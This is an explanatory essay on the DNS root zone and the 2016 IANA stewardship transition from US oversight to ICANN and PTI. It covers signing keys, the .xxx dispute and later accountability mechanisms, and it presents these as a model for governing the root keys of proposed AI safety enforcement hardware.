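# The IANA Stewardship Transition as a Model for Controlling the Keys of AI Safety Hardware

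## What are the DNS root and a root of trust?

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as www.example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use to reach one another, which are hard to remember and can change. The root zone, at the top of the hierarchy of names, is a short file that lists every top-level domain (.com, .org, .uk and so on) and the servers that answer for each. An agency of the US government supervised changes to this file until 30 September 2016. Since then ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, has been responsible for it under rules that its own community wrote. The handover is called the IANA stewardship transition, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, the old name for the work of keeping the internet's central registries. In the newer field of hardware to enforce safety rules on AI systems, it is also an open question who may control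 a key that machines all over the world depend on.

### One name lookup

When someone types www.example.com into a browser, the browser sends a request for the site's address to a resolver. A resolver is a server that looks names up for users, and it usually belongs to their internet provider or employer. *Brief Overview of the Root Server System* (Conrad, 2020) describes what happens when the resolver has no stored answer. The resolver sends the request to a root server. The root zone contains nothing below the top-level domains, so the root server returns a referral, which is a list of the name servers for .com. The resolver sends the same request to one of these and receives a second referral, this time to the name servers for example.com. One of those has the address, and the resolver passes it back to the browser within milliseconds of the original request.

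A resolver cannot use the DNS to find its first root server, because it has to reach a root server before it can look anything up. Resolver software therefore comes with a file of 26 addresses, two for each of the 13 official root server identities. Someone has to supply that file from outside the DNS, and the same problem arises with keys.

Most lookups don't involve the root. A resolver stores each referral for a set time, typically 48 hours for root data, and since a single resolver may serve thousands or millions of devices, it nearly always has the addresses of the .com servers stored already. According to the root server operators' *FAQ*, typically less than 1% of queries require fresh contact with the root. Routers direct internet traffic, and the belief that root servers do so is a myth that two of the operators' engineers corrected in ICANN's *How it Works* (2026), a public question-and-answer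 session.

The root also matters because every lookup depends on a root entry that the resolver obtained at some point. If the entry for Sweden's .se disappeared or listed the wrong servers, names under .se would start to fail over about two days, as stored copies of the entry expired. The file is small (one of the engineers recalled that it used to fit on a floppy disk) and anybody can download it, but few have the authority to change it.

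### Why everyone needs the same root

In May 2000 the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the technical design of the internet, published a memo arguing against a second public root. IAB (2000) warned that with more than one root, two people who click on the same link through different internet providers could reach different sites, whatever the page's author intended.

The DNS protocol has no remedy for this. It assumes that each domain, including the root, has one maintainer, and a resolver cannot detect that two parties have defined a name differently or choose between the definitions. The resolver returns the first set of records it finds. The memo considers letting two authorities share a domain by rule, with one taking the names that have an odd number of characters and the other taking the names that have an even number. But they would first have to agree on the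 rule, which would again create a single name space under a single set of rules.

Several groups run alternative roots with their own top-level domains, and anyone who operates a resolver can switch to one, so the memo goes a little too far in calling a second public root technically infeasible. But these groups cannot offer a name that works for everybody, because a user whose resolver follows ICANN's root will not reach it. A *global* directory therefore requires a unique root, and that uniqueness holds because almost all resolver operators follow the same root. The Board partly concedes this when it remarks that every resolver in effect "delegates" the root to servers of its choice.

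The argument shows that there must be one list and one agreed set of rules for changing it, but not which company, government or association should keep the list. Engineering alone cannot settle that question.

### The parties

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, was founded in 1998 and coordinates policy on domain names. Its policymaking is *multistakeholder*, meaning that companies, engineers, civil society, users and governments decide jointly, rather than governments alone.

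IANA is best understood as a set of tasks, called the IANA functions, which consist of keeping three kinds of registry: the root zone, the top-level pools of internet addresses, and the protocol parameters (the code numbers that internet standards use). An ICANN affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers, or PTI, has performed these functions since October 2016. For the root, IANA's *Root Zone Management* lists the duties as assigning a manager to each top-level domain, recording the technical data and publishing a registry of who runs each domain.

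Verisign, the American company that also runs .com, is the Root Zone Maintainer. It edits the root zone file, signs it and distributes it.

Twelve root server operators then publish the file to the world. Those listed in IANA's *Root Name Servers* include ICANN, two universities, NASA, the US Army's research laboratory, Netnod in Sweden, and Verisign, which runs two of the 13 server identities. In March 2026, 2,015 machines served the 13 identities. A routing technique called anycast lets many machines share one address, and the network delivers each query to one of them, usually one close by. All the machines serve the same data, and the operators have committed to serving it complete and unmodified.

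The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, oversaw the IANA functions by contract until the handover of 2016.

### What a signature proves

Digital signatures let a resolver check that nobody has tampered with a referral on the way. They depend on a pair of matching keys, long numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key freely. The owner can use the private key to compute a short piece of data, called a signature, from any file. Anyone with the public key can then test whether the signature matches the file. The test fails if even a single character of the file has changed. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

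A device that checks programs against a stored public key accepts anything signed with the matching private key. Suppose a small controller runs a pump in a waterworks, and its maker stored a public key in the chip at the factory. The controller installs a new program only if the program's signature passes a check against that key, so an outsider who writes a malicious program cannot install it. But if a thief copies the maker's private key and signs the same program, the controller installs it. The check establishes that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the program is safe, that the maker approved it, or that the signer obtained the key honestly.

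The public key in the controller is a *trust anchor*, a key that a device holds in advance and uses to check signatures. The term *root of trust* is broader. It covers any key or component that a system trusts without further proof and on which its other checks depend. In the controller, this includes both the stored key and the circuit that checks signatures, since an attacker who could replace either one could get a program accepted without stealing the private key. The controller can also come to trust keys it did not originally hold. For example, the maker might use the factory key to sign a second key, then use the second key to sign programs. The controller would accept those programs because it can trace their signatures back to the factory key.

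The DNS works in this way wherever its operators have turned on the DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC), which add signatures to DNS data. *Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wijayatunga, 2026) describes a chain of trust in which each zone authenticates the zones below it, so the root confirms the key of .com and .com confirms the key of example.com. The root has no parent to confirm its key, so a resolver must already hold the root's public key, just as it must hold the addresses of the root servers. This key is the public half of the root's Key Signing Key (KSK), and IANA publishes it in *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* as the trust anchor for resolver operators to install. The KSK signs the zone-signing key, which Verisign uses to sign the contents of the root zone from day to day.

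No central office can replace the anchor all at once, because it sits in other people's machines. Nothing above the root can announce a new key, so the current key has to sign its successor, and resolvers then need time to pick up the new one, as APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) explains. In the most recent change, the new public key appeared in the root zone in January 2025, and its private half began signing 21 months later, on 11 October 2026. ICANN (2026) had warned in May 2026 that resolvers without the new key might stop resolving names. Four days after the new key began signing, ICANN announced that the switch had gone to plan and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's .jp domain.

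Signatures have also moved the seat of power in the DNS. The Board's memo of 2000 worried about malicious root servers, which a resolver had no good way to tell from honest ones. A resolver that checks signatures can take its copy of the data from anywhere, because it discards signed data that fail the test. For such a resolver the identity of the server matters much less, and the identity of whoever controls the key matters a great deal more. (Resolvers that do not check are no better off than before.)

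### Deciding, preparing and holding the key

In the waterworks example, a legitimate program goes through three steps before it reaches the pump. A safety committee decides that the pump should run more slowly at night, an engineer turns that decision into a file, and a custodian takes the private key out of a safe and signs the file. Each of them holds a separate power and can abuse it in a different way. The committee can approve something foolish. The engineer can slip in a change that the committee never discussed. The custodian can refuse to sign what the committee approved, or sign something it never saw.

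The same powers exist at the root of the DNS, although the labels are not official ones:

- *Deciding* is settling what the root zone ought to contain, which includes both the general policy and the approval of a particular request.
- *Preparing* is turning an approved change into the exact data that will carry the signature.
- *Key custody* is control over the private keys, and with it the ability to sign or to withhold a signature.

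When the organisation that runs .se wants to change its list of servers, it sends a request to ICANN. IANA staff review the request under policy made by ICANN's community and send the change to Verisign. Verisign adds it to the root zone file, signs the result with the zone-signing key and sends it to the root server operators. Nearly all their machines load it within a couple of minutes. The zone-signing key is itself signed with the key-signing key (KSK), which IANA keeps and uses only at ceremonies before outside witnesses.

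Verisign and ICANN each have a part in more than one of the three powers. Verisign prepares the file and holds the everyday key. ICANN hosts the policy process and, through IANA, looks after the key at the top. The powers are still deliberately divided. Ken Renard, who works for one of the root server operators, told the ICANN session that nobody wanted a single organisation to control the entire system or to be able to make changes on its own. The operators, whom he called "just the IT department in the basement", have none of the three powers and no access to the keys.

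A resolver, however, cannot detect any of this. It accepts any change with a valid signature, whether the change was approved through a long public process or invented by one person with the key. Only contracts, procedures, locked rooms and other people's readiness to object tie the key holder to the people who are supposed to decide. Key custody is therefore the most dangerous of the three powers to leave with a single party, but it is not the only one that matters. If an honest custodian signs every file that arrives, whoever prepares the files effectively controls the key.

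### Why compare this with AI hardware

Enforcement hardware means chips or sealed modules that would let an AI computation run only if it met stated rules. One proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would surround an AI chip with a tamper-resistant enclosure and add a processor that checks or restricts what the chip does, following a signed set of rules that can change over time. Like the pump controller, the device would accept any rules with a valid signature, so whoever controlled its root keys could tighten the rules, loosen them or perhaps stop the chips altogether. A government that allowed these devices into its data centres would want to know who decides on the rules, who prepares them and who holds the key, and it would object if a rival did all three. The DNS root is a worldwide root of trust that one state supervised until it handed that role to a non-governmental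 body, and there are now ten years of experience since the handover to examine. AI has no comparable case because no such hardware regime is in operation.

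## What did the US government control, and how did it hand it over?

The US government's authority over the root came from contracts, not from any statute. It held those contracts because it had paid for the research that led to the internet. In 1972 Jon Postel, a graduate student in Los Angeles, proposed that "a czar (me?)" should hand out the official numbers that network programs used. He kept such lists for more than two decades as an unwritten part of research projects that the Defense Department funded, according to the ICANN Security and Stability Advisory Committee's *Overview and History of the IANA Functions* (2014). No one wrote the job into a contract until the late 1990s.

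By the time of the handover, NTIA had two relevant agreements, one with ICANN and one with Verisign. The IANA functions contract authorised ICANN to do IANA's work. NTIA first awarded it in February 2000 and made new awards in 2001, 2003, 2006 and 2012, always at no cost to the government. Under a separate cooperative agreement, Verisign made changes to the root zone file, but only after NTIA had authorised each one. ICANN could therefore approve a change but could not carry it out itself.

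NTIA also had looser ties to ICANN as an organisation. The last of these, the 2009 Affirmation of Commitments, set up regular reviews of ICANN's performance and let either side withdraw at any time, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* (September 2016) explains. NTIA never had a regulator's authority over ICANN, and its practical power lay in the root zone. It had no part in managing internet addresses or protocol parameters, according to its *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016).

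### One change under the old rules

In a slide presentation, NTIA (2014) illustrated its role with an imaginary top-level domain, .ntia, whose manager wants to replace the name server NS2 with NS4. The manager sends the request to ICANN, which gives it a number and runs technical checks. In an automated, digitally signed email to NTIA, ICANN then lists the old and new servers, certifies that it has followed its procedures and asks for authorisation. NTIA authorises the change by secure email or through a web page. Verisign runs its own checks, edits the root zone file and tells NTIA and ICANN the serial number of the first version that contains NS4. ICANN then notifies the manager.

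NTIA checked that ICANN's message had arrived securely, contained the standard information, certified that ICANN had followed the rules and asked for authorisation. NTIA therefore mostly took ICANN's word that the rules had been followed, and it did not test NS4 or consider whether the swap was sensible.

Adding a top-level domain, or transferring an existing one to another manager, required an extra review. ICANN sent NTIA a report on the case, and NTIA checked it for gaps and errors before ICANN could submit the change to the root zone file. In November 2014 NTIA received 47 requests to change the root zone file, 30 to change the database of contact details and 22 for new or transferred domains. It answered all of them within 24 hours. ICANN and Verisign's *Root Zone Administrator Proposal*, their plan for removing NTIA from the system, suggests that NTIA also had to authorise the files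 in which ICANN's key-signing key is used to sign Verisign's zone-signing key.

NTIA called this work "clerical", and it usually was, but the agency could veto ICANN's decisions before they went to Verisign. NTIA did not decide what the root should contain, prepare the file or keep a key.

### The power to say no

Karl Auerbach, an ICANN critic who had once been elected to its board, thought the slides left out the important fact that NTIA had set these steps for itself and could drop them at any time. In a comment on the news site CircleID, he wrote that NTIA could ignore or alter what ICANN sent, or write its own instructions to Verisign, and he believed this was more than conjecture. The Congressional Research Service, however, states that NTIA never refused to approve an IANA action that ICANN had directed.

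NTIA once put heavy pressure on ICANN without a formal refusal. In June 2005, news broke that ICANN had decided to approve ICM Registry's application to run .xxx, a top-level domain for pornography. Conservative Christian groups complained to the Commerce Department. NTIA staff at first told them that the agency could judge only the technical side of a domain name, and gave them the phone numbers of ICANN's executives. By August the department had changed course, and the head of NTIA, Michael Gallagher, called the volume of letters and emails "unprecedented" and urged ICANN to postpone the domain, as the Los Angeles Times (2005) reported. ICANN rejected .xxx in May 2006.

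ICM Registry obtained 88 pages of the department's papers under the Freedom of Information Act. The Internet Governance Project's *Review of Documents Released under the Freedom of Information Act* (2006) used them to reconstruct the order of events. The project is a policy research and advocacy group run by Milton Mueller, a professor who has followed ICANN since its founding. ICANN and the US government had publicly attributed the delay to a letter from the chair of ICANN's committee of governments. In the papers, Gallagher's letter comes first, and according to the review, his staff spent the following months urging other governments to object. This is a critic's reading of heavily redacted papers, which do not show why the department changed its mind. A court later listed some drafts the department had withheld, including one on "procedural options" for .xxx. The Internet Governance Project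 thought officials might have considered overruling ICANN, but the titles of drafts cannot establish that.

The dates of the letters are enough to damage the agency's claim that its role was clerical. It asked for a delay because of what a domain was for, and ICANN knew that the agency would later have to authorise that domain. The review's broader conclusion that any single government supervising the root will bring its domestic politics with it is also hard to dispute.

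ICANN eventually accepted .xxx. The Obama administration disliked that decision too, but this time NTIA held back. Its new head, Lawrence Strickling, wrote to a European commissioner in April 2011 that a unilateral reversal would not be in the long-term interest of the United States or the internet community. Shull, Twomey and Yoo (2017), in *Legal Mechanisms for Governing the Transition of Key Domain Name Functions*, quote the letter as evidence that this part of US oversight had become largely symbolic. (Twomey had been ICANN's president during the first .xxx dispute.)

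NTIA then more openly used its power to award the contract to someone else. In November 2011 it invited bids for a new IANA contract with stricter terms, including a separation between making policy and carrying it out, and a company-wide conflict-of-interest policy. In March 2012 it cancelled the tender because no bid met the requirements, according to the official notice that CircleID (2012) reproduced. ICANN received a six-month extension, which iTnews' *ICANN's grip over IANA in danger* called a "stay of execution". ICANN won the second tender that July, and NTIA never awarded the contract to anyone else.

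Supporters of NTIA's role called this power a "backstop", a last defence if ICANN went bankrupt, stopped doing its work or fell under the control of one group. The power also gave NTIA leverage in ordinary times. In *Statement of Danielle L. Kehl*, her testimony on behalf of the think tank New America to a House subcommittee, Kehl (2015) argued that the possibility of a new tender had allowed NTIA to extract promises from ICANN about how it ran itself. ICANN therefore had good reason not to provoke a refusal, so the veto may have had an effect even though NTIA never refused a request.

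### Why Washington gave it up

The US government had said from the start that its role was temporary. In July 1997 President Clinton directed the Commerce Department to privatise the domain name system. The department's White Paper of June 1998, a statement of policy, promised to recognise a new non-profit corporation that private internet interests would form. The corporation would be based in the United States, and its board would represent registries, engineers, internet providers and users from around the world. NTIA would go on buying the IANA services only until private management was complete. ICANN became that corporation, but the government took another 18 years to complete the handover.

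In *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025), his history of the transition, Mueller blames part of the delay on ICANN itself. According to the Internet Governance Project's summary of the book (2025), ICANN's instability and weak accountability in its early years helped keep the US government in control. Mueller gave an example in an interview with Hendrix, *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us* (2025). The Commerce Department had wanted ICANN to have members who would help elect the board. ICANN delayed the elections and reduced the number of elected seats. When several critics won anyway, the rest of the board excluded them from its decisions, and ICANN later abolished the elections. After that, few people outside ICANN wanted it to be independent. Mueller was a participant who campaigned for elections and later for the transition, but he is criticising the organisation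 whose independence he supported.

Foreign governments objected that the United States advocated governance by all stakeholders while keeping a special role for itself. In 2011 India proposed that a United Nations committee of 50 countries take over much of ICANN's policy work, with business, civil society and engineers confined to advisory groups. At the end of 2012, other governments attacked the American position at a conference held by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, to revise its global regulations. Mueller told Hendrix that around this time the administration came to believe its best response was to keep its 1998 promise.

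In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, disclosed the agency's worldwide surveillance. Mueller's book acknowledges that US control of ICANN had played no part in the spying, but the disclosures discredited the claim that Washington was a neutral steward. In the Montevideo Statement of October 2013, the heads of ICANN, the main internet standards body and the five regional address registries deplored the surveillance and called for the IANA functions to be globalized faster, with all governments on an equal footing. Kehl took this as evidence that others would have tried to force NTIA to act if it had not moved first. In Mueller's account, the disclosures sped up a decision that was already forming. The two views are compatible, and in both, Washington's position was getting harder to defend each year.

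### NTIA's conditions

On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to hand over its role, and asked ICANN to bring the interested parties together to write a plan. The plan needed broad support in the internet community and had to meet four conditions, which NTIA later explained in more detail:

- *Support and enhance the multistakeholder model.* The drafting had to be open and start from the bottom, and changes to the registries had to follow policies that the community had made.
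- *Maintain the security, stability and resilience of the DNS.* Authority had to stay dispersed, so that no single point could fail or fall under one party's control, and the legal environment had to be stable.
- *Meet the needs of the customers of the IANA services.* The operator needed clear targets and audits, and making policy had to stay separate from carrying it out.
- *Maintain the openness of the internet.* Administration had to remain neutral, so that nobody could use the root to interfere with free expression.

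By the last of these standards NTIA's own conduct over .xxx would have counted as a failure.

NTIA added that it would reject any plan that replaced it with a government-led or intergovernmental body. This settled the largest political question before drafting began. The community could design the new arrangement, but it could not give NTIA's role to the United Nations or any group of states. The head of the ITU, which was the obvious intergovernmental candidate, nonetheless welcomed the announcement in a statement that CircleID (2014) published. Mueller warned on the same page that ICANN, like all organisations, wanted autonomy and that other forces would have to "keep it in check".

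### Three plans and a gap

A coordination group of 30 people from 13 communities began work in the summer of 2014. It asked the users of each IANA function for a separate proposal by 15 January 2015. The numbers community, made up of the five regional registries that distribute internet addresses, met the deadline. So did the protocol community, which works through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main standards body, but the names community did not.

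The regional registries and the IETF were separate from ICANN and already had agreements with it. The registries could sign a contract with ICANN, set service levels and appoint a committee to watch its performance, while the IETF kept its existing agreements. For names, however, ICANN both hosted the policymaking and did the IANA work, so once NTIA's contract ended, no outside body would be left to hold a contract with ICANN.

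The names group, with 19 appointed members and 115 other participants, debated whether a new organisation should take NTIA's place and award the contract (the external model) or ICANN should keep the function under stronger controls (the internal model). Shull and colleagues had suggested moving NTIA's contract terms into agreements between ICANN and the customers of its services. They also wanted an independent panel to hear appeals, because IANA must sometimes act against a customer, for instance when it transfers a country's domain to another manager. A customer who is about to lose a domain cannot be the judge of whether IANA acted properly.

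The final proposal combined the two models. ICANN would take over NTIA's role as overseer and set up an affiliate, the future PTI, to do the IANA work under contract. ICANN would then be supervising its own subsidiary, so the arrangement could be no more trustworthy than ICANN's board. The names group therefore made its proposal conditional on a reform letting the community overrule the board. NTIA's Strickling likewise told the Senate in February 2015 that the work on the proposal and the work on the reform were "directly linked" and that both had to be finished before any transition.

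A parallel group worked on that reform. ICANN's constituent bodies appointed its members, who decided by consensus. Anyone else could join the discussion but had no part in the decision. The group separated the measures that ICANN had to adopt or commit to before the handover from matters that could wait, such as human rights and the law that should govern ICANN. Among the measures required before the handover, it proposed the Empowered Community, a legal body through which ICANN's constituent groups could reject certain board decisions and remove directors. The Internet Governance Project describes this stage as a struggle between the community and ICANN's managers and lawyers.

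Verisign's agreement had to be dealt with separately. Soon after the announcement, the Internet Governance Project had objected that the United States would still control the root while that agreement stayed in force. John Curran, the head of the North American address registry, replied that NTIA had said in its published answers to questions that Verisign's tasks might be part of the process. In March 2015 NTIA asked ICANN and Verisign for a plan. They proposed building a second copy of the root zone management system that worked the same way but without NTIA's authorisation step.

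### Testing for capture

The accountability group tested its proposals against 37 hypothetical events, which it called stress tests. These included ICANN's insolvency, a failure to process changes to the root, a lawsuit, a board that ignores the bylaws and a merger with an unaccountable third party. For each one, the group could ask where ICANN was vulnerable, which remedies already existed, which were missing and how much the proposals would help. It also asked whether somebody could use the new powers to paralyse ICANN, because a check that anyone can invoke at any time is itself dangerous.

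One contingency was that a single group of stakeholders, such as governments, would capture ICANN. Governments advise ICANN's board through the Governmental Advisory Committee, which decided by consensus, so one country's formal objection could block a piece of advice. But the committee could change its own voting rule. If it adopted majority voting, 60 out of 100 governments could advise ICANN to give a small territory's top-level domain to a larger neighbour, even if the other 40 objected. Under the old contract, NTIA could have refused to authorise the transfer, but after the handover the US government would no longer have that power.

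The group left governments free to vote as they liked but changed the effect of their vote. Under its proposal, the board has to look for a mutually acceptable solution only if the committee adopted the advice by full consensus, with no formal objection. Even then, the board can reject the advice if at least 60% of its members vote to do so. In the example, if any one of the 40 governments formally objects, the board no longer has to look for such a solution. New bylaws would also forbid ICANN to violate its bylaws, even on the advice of governments.

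The proposal closes the gap without a supervising state, but it works only if at least one government is willing to object openly. A board that wanted to please a majority of governments could still do what they asked if the bylaws allowed it, so the group also needed a way for others to overrule the board.

### The fight in Washington

NTIA had first planned to let the contract lapse in September 2015, but extended it by a year because the drafting took too long. On 10 March 2016 ICANN's board accepted the combined plan and sent it to NTIA. By then, according to NTIA, the participants had spent more than 26,000 working hours on it and held more than 600 meetings and calls.

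NTIA approved the plan on 9 June. It had compared the plan with its conditions for the transition and consulted other federal agencies. It had also applied a standard framework for internal controls, which Congress's audit office had recommended after finding that NTIA had no formal method of evaluation. A panel of corporate governance experts reviewed the accountability reforms and found them sound. These checks gave some protection against a careless approval but less against bias, because NTIA wanted the transition to go ahead and had written the conditions itself.

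Opposition in Congress began within weeks of the announcement in 2014. In June 2015, the House passed the DOTCOM Act by 378 votes to 25. It would have given Congress 30 legislative days to examine the final plan, but it never became law. On 8 June 2016, the day before NTIA's approval, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the Protecting Internet Freedom Act, which would have forbidden NTIA to give up its role unless Congress passed a law expressly allowing it.

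Opponents mainly feared that China, Russia or other authoritarian states would gain influence over ICANN once the United States had left, and would use it to censor the internet. NTIA answered that it had refused any government-led replacement and had found that the plan did not create one. Supporters added that the American contract was the best argument for United Nations control, since the United States could hardly ask other governments to stay out while keeping its own role. The contract's record favours NTIA. The agency was not known to have used its veto to stop foreign censorship, and the clearest case of a government pressing ICANN over the purpose of a domain was the American campaign against .xxx. But no foreign government had yet tried to exploit a root without a US backstop, so neither side could prove its case from experience.

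A more cautious group of critics wanted a delay. They argued that NTIA could extend the contract until 2019 but could never reverse the transition, and that the accountability group had not yet dealt with human rights or with which law should govern ICANN. NTIA maintained that ICANN had matured enough. Supporters of the timetable warned that a postponement after two years of work would suggest that the US government was not serious and would strengthen the governments that wanted the UN to take over. The case for delay was the opponents' strongest argument, because another year of the old contract would have let them see how the new powers worked while NTIA could still step in. The harm from waiting would have been diplomatic and much harder to measure than this benefit.

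Two objections were legal. Cruz and others argued that the contract involved government property, which under the Constitution only Congress can dispose of. NTIA replied that it did not, and that since an agency needs no special law to buy a service, it needs none to stop buying it. Critics also pointed out that no contract guaranteed American control of .mil and .gov, the domains of the US military and of government bodies. In an exchange of letters in June 2016, ICANN promised not to transfer these domains without NTIA's written approval. Cruz's bill demanded a binding contract that would secure them forever, which his supporters rightly said would be stronger than a letter.

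For two years Congress had also barred NTIA from spending money to give up its role. The ban for fiscal year 2016 stated that it would not apply in the following year, which began on 1 October 2016, so it would end on the same night as the contract unless Congress intervened. The House Appropriations Committee had put a new ban into its spending bill, but that ban did not become law in time. Cruz's bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

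Mueller told Hendrix that the dispute was between "tech nationalists" and "globalists", and that the nationalists were still a small minority in the Senate. The administration also won support by presenting an independent ICANN as a defence against governments that wanted more control, according to *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*, Georgia Tech's summary of Mueller's book.

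Four states sued in a last attempt to stop the handover, but a federal judge in Texas refused to issue an injunction (AFP, 2016, *US cuts cord on internet oversight*). The contract expired at the end of 30 September 2016, and from the next day managers no longer needed the Commerce Department's authorisation to replace a name server.

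## Who can change the root zone now?

Suppose the organisation that runs Sweden's .se wants to replace one of its name servers. Its staff enter the new server's name and addresses in the Root Zone Management System, a website that PTI operates. PTI's software then tests whether the new server is reachable, answers for .se, and gives answers that match those of the other servers on the list. If the server fails, PTI asks the organisation to fix the fault before the request proceeds, since a broken server in the root zone could slow or disrupt lookups for .se names.

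PTI must also check that the request is genuine. The contacts the manager has named for the domain must confirm it, which prevents an outsider from redirecting a whole country's domain names by submitting a false request. A PTI staff member then reviews the request and sends it to Verisign.

Verisign runs its own technical checks, edits the root zone file, signs it and passes it to the root server operators. It normally publishes a new version twice a day. Once the new entry appears in the published file, PTI tells the manager and closes the request.

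### What happened to NTIA's job

Until 2016, Verisign would have needed NTIA's authorisation to act on this request. The transition plan removed that step. NTIA had checked only the form of ICANN's messages and had never refused one, so an ordinary change gets about as much scrutiny as it did before. However, there is no longer a third organisation that can stop a change before it takes effect. Verisign can object when a server fails a test, but it has no mandate to judge whether PTI should have accepted the request.

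Transferring a country's domain to another manager still involves a second review. PTI writes a report on the case, and ICANN's board confirms that PTI followed the procedure. NTIA used to review such cases in much the same way, but the reviewer is now the board of PTI's parent organisation.

NTIA also had a say in large technical changes, such as adding signatures to the root in 2010. The plan created the Root Zone Evolution Review Committee to consider such changes. Its nine members come from ICANN's board, PTI, Verisign, the root server operators, the IETF and other bodies with a stake in the root. The committee studies proposed changes to the design of the root zone and of the systems that produce and distribute it, then advises ICANN's board, which decides. In 2021, for example, it backed adding a checksum that lets anyone with a copy of the root zone test whether the copy is complete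 and unaltered. The checksum was added in 2023. The committee is not involved in individual requests like the one from .se.

Outside supervision of ordinary changes therefore now comes after they are made. The risk is reduced because the root zone is public. Anyone can compare today's file with yesterday's, and the manager of .se would soon notice a change it had not requested. Verisign could publish a correction within hours, although resolvers that had stored the bad entry might keep using it for up to two days. Late supervision would be much riskier for a system whose changes were secret or irreversible.

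### PTI's contract and the people who watch it

PTI is a Californian non-profit corporation whose only member is ICANN. Three of its five directors work for ICANN or PTI, and ICANN's nominating committee nominates the other two. PTI does the naming work under a contract with ICANN that sets out its duties, targets and reporting requirements. A parent and its subsidiary are unlikely to sue each other, so the contract does little to constrain PTI unless outsiders can see whether PTI keeps to it and can act if it doesn't.

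The targets, called service levels, cover separate stages of a request, including how fast PTI acknowledges it, how long the technical tests take and how long staff take to process it. A single figure for the whole request would be misleading, because a request can spend weeks waiting for the manager's own people to confirm it. Other targets cover accuracy. NTIA said the plan would give IANA's customers better service levels, among other things. PTI publishes its results, and *CEO Report to the Board* (Lindqvist, 2025) lists them among ICANN's key indicators, along with its finances and staffing.

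The Customer Standing Committee reviews PTI's performance every month. Its four regular members come from registries, the organisations that run top-level domains. Two are from country-code registries and two are from registries for generic domains such as .com. Other parts of the ICANN community send liaisons. If PTI keeps missing a target, the committee can take the matter to PTI's management, then PTI's board, then ICANN's leadership. It cannot fine PTI, reverse a change or dismiss anyone.

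The committee's members depend on PTI's work and will quickly notice if it becomes slow or careless, but they are less well placed to notice unfairness. If PTI handled a disputed transfer badly but dealt with everyone else's requests on time, the monthly figures could still look excellent.

Broader questions go to the IANA Naming Function Review, in which a team from across the ICANN community examines PTI's work under the contract. The team can recommend changes to the contract or, in the extreme case, the first steps towards finding another operator. Samantha Eisner, one of ICANN's lawyers, said at a public forum in June that ICANN had run two of these periodic reviews since 2016 (ICANN, 2026).

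Verisign works under a different contract with ICANN, the Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement, which first took effect in 2016 with a term of eight years. It requires Verisign to carry out the changes PTI sends and to meet targets of its own. It also allows ICANN's community to call for another company to take over. The Customer Standing Committee does not supervise Verisign.

Under these two contracts, ICANN is the client of both PTI and Verisign, whereas Verisign used to answer to NTIA. PTI and Verisign are still separate organisations with different staff, so one careless or corrupt employee would still have trouble pushing a false change through both. But if ICANN's leadership were the problem, this separation would offer less protection than the old one did.

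### How PTI could lose the work

The community's version of NTIA's power to award the IANA contract to someone else is a procedure in ICANN's bylaws:

1. The Customer Standing Committee finds a failure that PTI has not corrected despite repeated complaints. ICANN's country-code and generic-domain councils can then open a special review, if each of them votes for it by a supermajority. (A regular periodic review can also start the process.)
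2. The review team recommends setting up a working group on separation. Both councils have to approve this by a supermajority, and ICANN's board then votes on it.
3. The working group decides how to solve the problem. It can leave the work with PTI, invite bids from other organisations or propose that PTI become independent of ICANN.
4. The two councils and the board vote again, this time on the working group's recommendation. The Empowered Community can reject the board's decision, as it can at the second step.
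5. ICANN signs a contract with the new operator, and PTI hands over its records and systems.

ICANN's board thus votes twice on whether ICANN's own affiliate should lose the work. To limit this conflict of interest, the bylaws require a two-thirds majority of the board to reject a recommendation that both councils have approved. The process could easily take years, so it offers little help against sudden abuse, though it is a credible threat to an operator whose service has been getting worse for a long time. The new operator would also need control of the root's signing key, or of a successor key that the world's resolvers already trusted. Both completed periodic reviews left the work with PTI.

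The other two groups of IANA customers can leave much more easily. The IETF has had an agreement with ICANN for protocol parameters since 2000, and either side can cancel it with six months' notice. The regional address registries signed a service agreement with ICANN in 2016 and can decline to renew it. ICANN subcontracts both jobs to PTI. Both communities have their own leaders who can act for them, so neither needs the consent of ICANN's board to leave. At the handover, the IETF's trust, which holds intellectual property for the standards community, became the owner of the IANA trademarks and the iana.org domain, so a new operator could keep using the IANA name.

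The managers of well over a thousand top-level domains, who include competing companies, universities and governments, have no such leadership outside ICANN. The root zone would also be technically harder to move. If the IETF moved its lists of code numbers to a new operator, engineers could keep reading them much as before. A new root zone operator would need Verisign to accept its instructions, and the root server operators and nearly all resolvers to use the resulting zone. The right to leave is therefore weakest for the root zone, where leaving would do more damage and a dishonest operator would be most dangerous.

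### The amendments of 2026

On 3 May 2026 ICANN's board approved changes to the rules for two of these checks. The amendment to Article 17 of the bylaws allows the Customer Standing Committee to have alternates. A quorum had required all four members, and Alejandra Reynoso, who chaired the forum in June, explained that sometimes one of them could not attend the monthly meetings even though they were scheduled well in advance. The amendment also lengthens the interval between reviews of the committee's effectiveness from three years to five. *Fundamental Bylaws Amendments to Articles 17 (Customer Standing Committee) and 18* adds that extra reviews remain possible in between.

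Article 18 governs the reviews of PTI's work. Each review used to be due five years after the previous review team first met. It is now due five years after that team delivers its final report to the board. Eisner said that the old rule in practice gave ICANN about three and a half years to carry out one set of recommendations before the next review began, and the second review team had asked for more time for the effects to show. If reviews keep taking about a year and a half, one will now start roughly every six and a half years.

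Both amendments are fundamental changes to the bylaws, so they needed the consent of the Empowered Community, which approved them. Four of its five groups, those for internet addresses, individual users, country-code domains and generic domains, approved both amendments, according to the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026), dated 3 July. The fifth group, the committee of governments, is not listed as approving them. Under the rules, a group that takes no action counts as abstaining.

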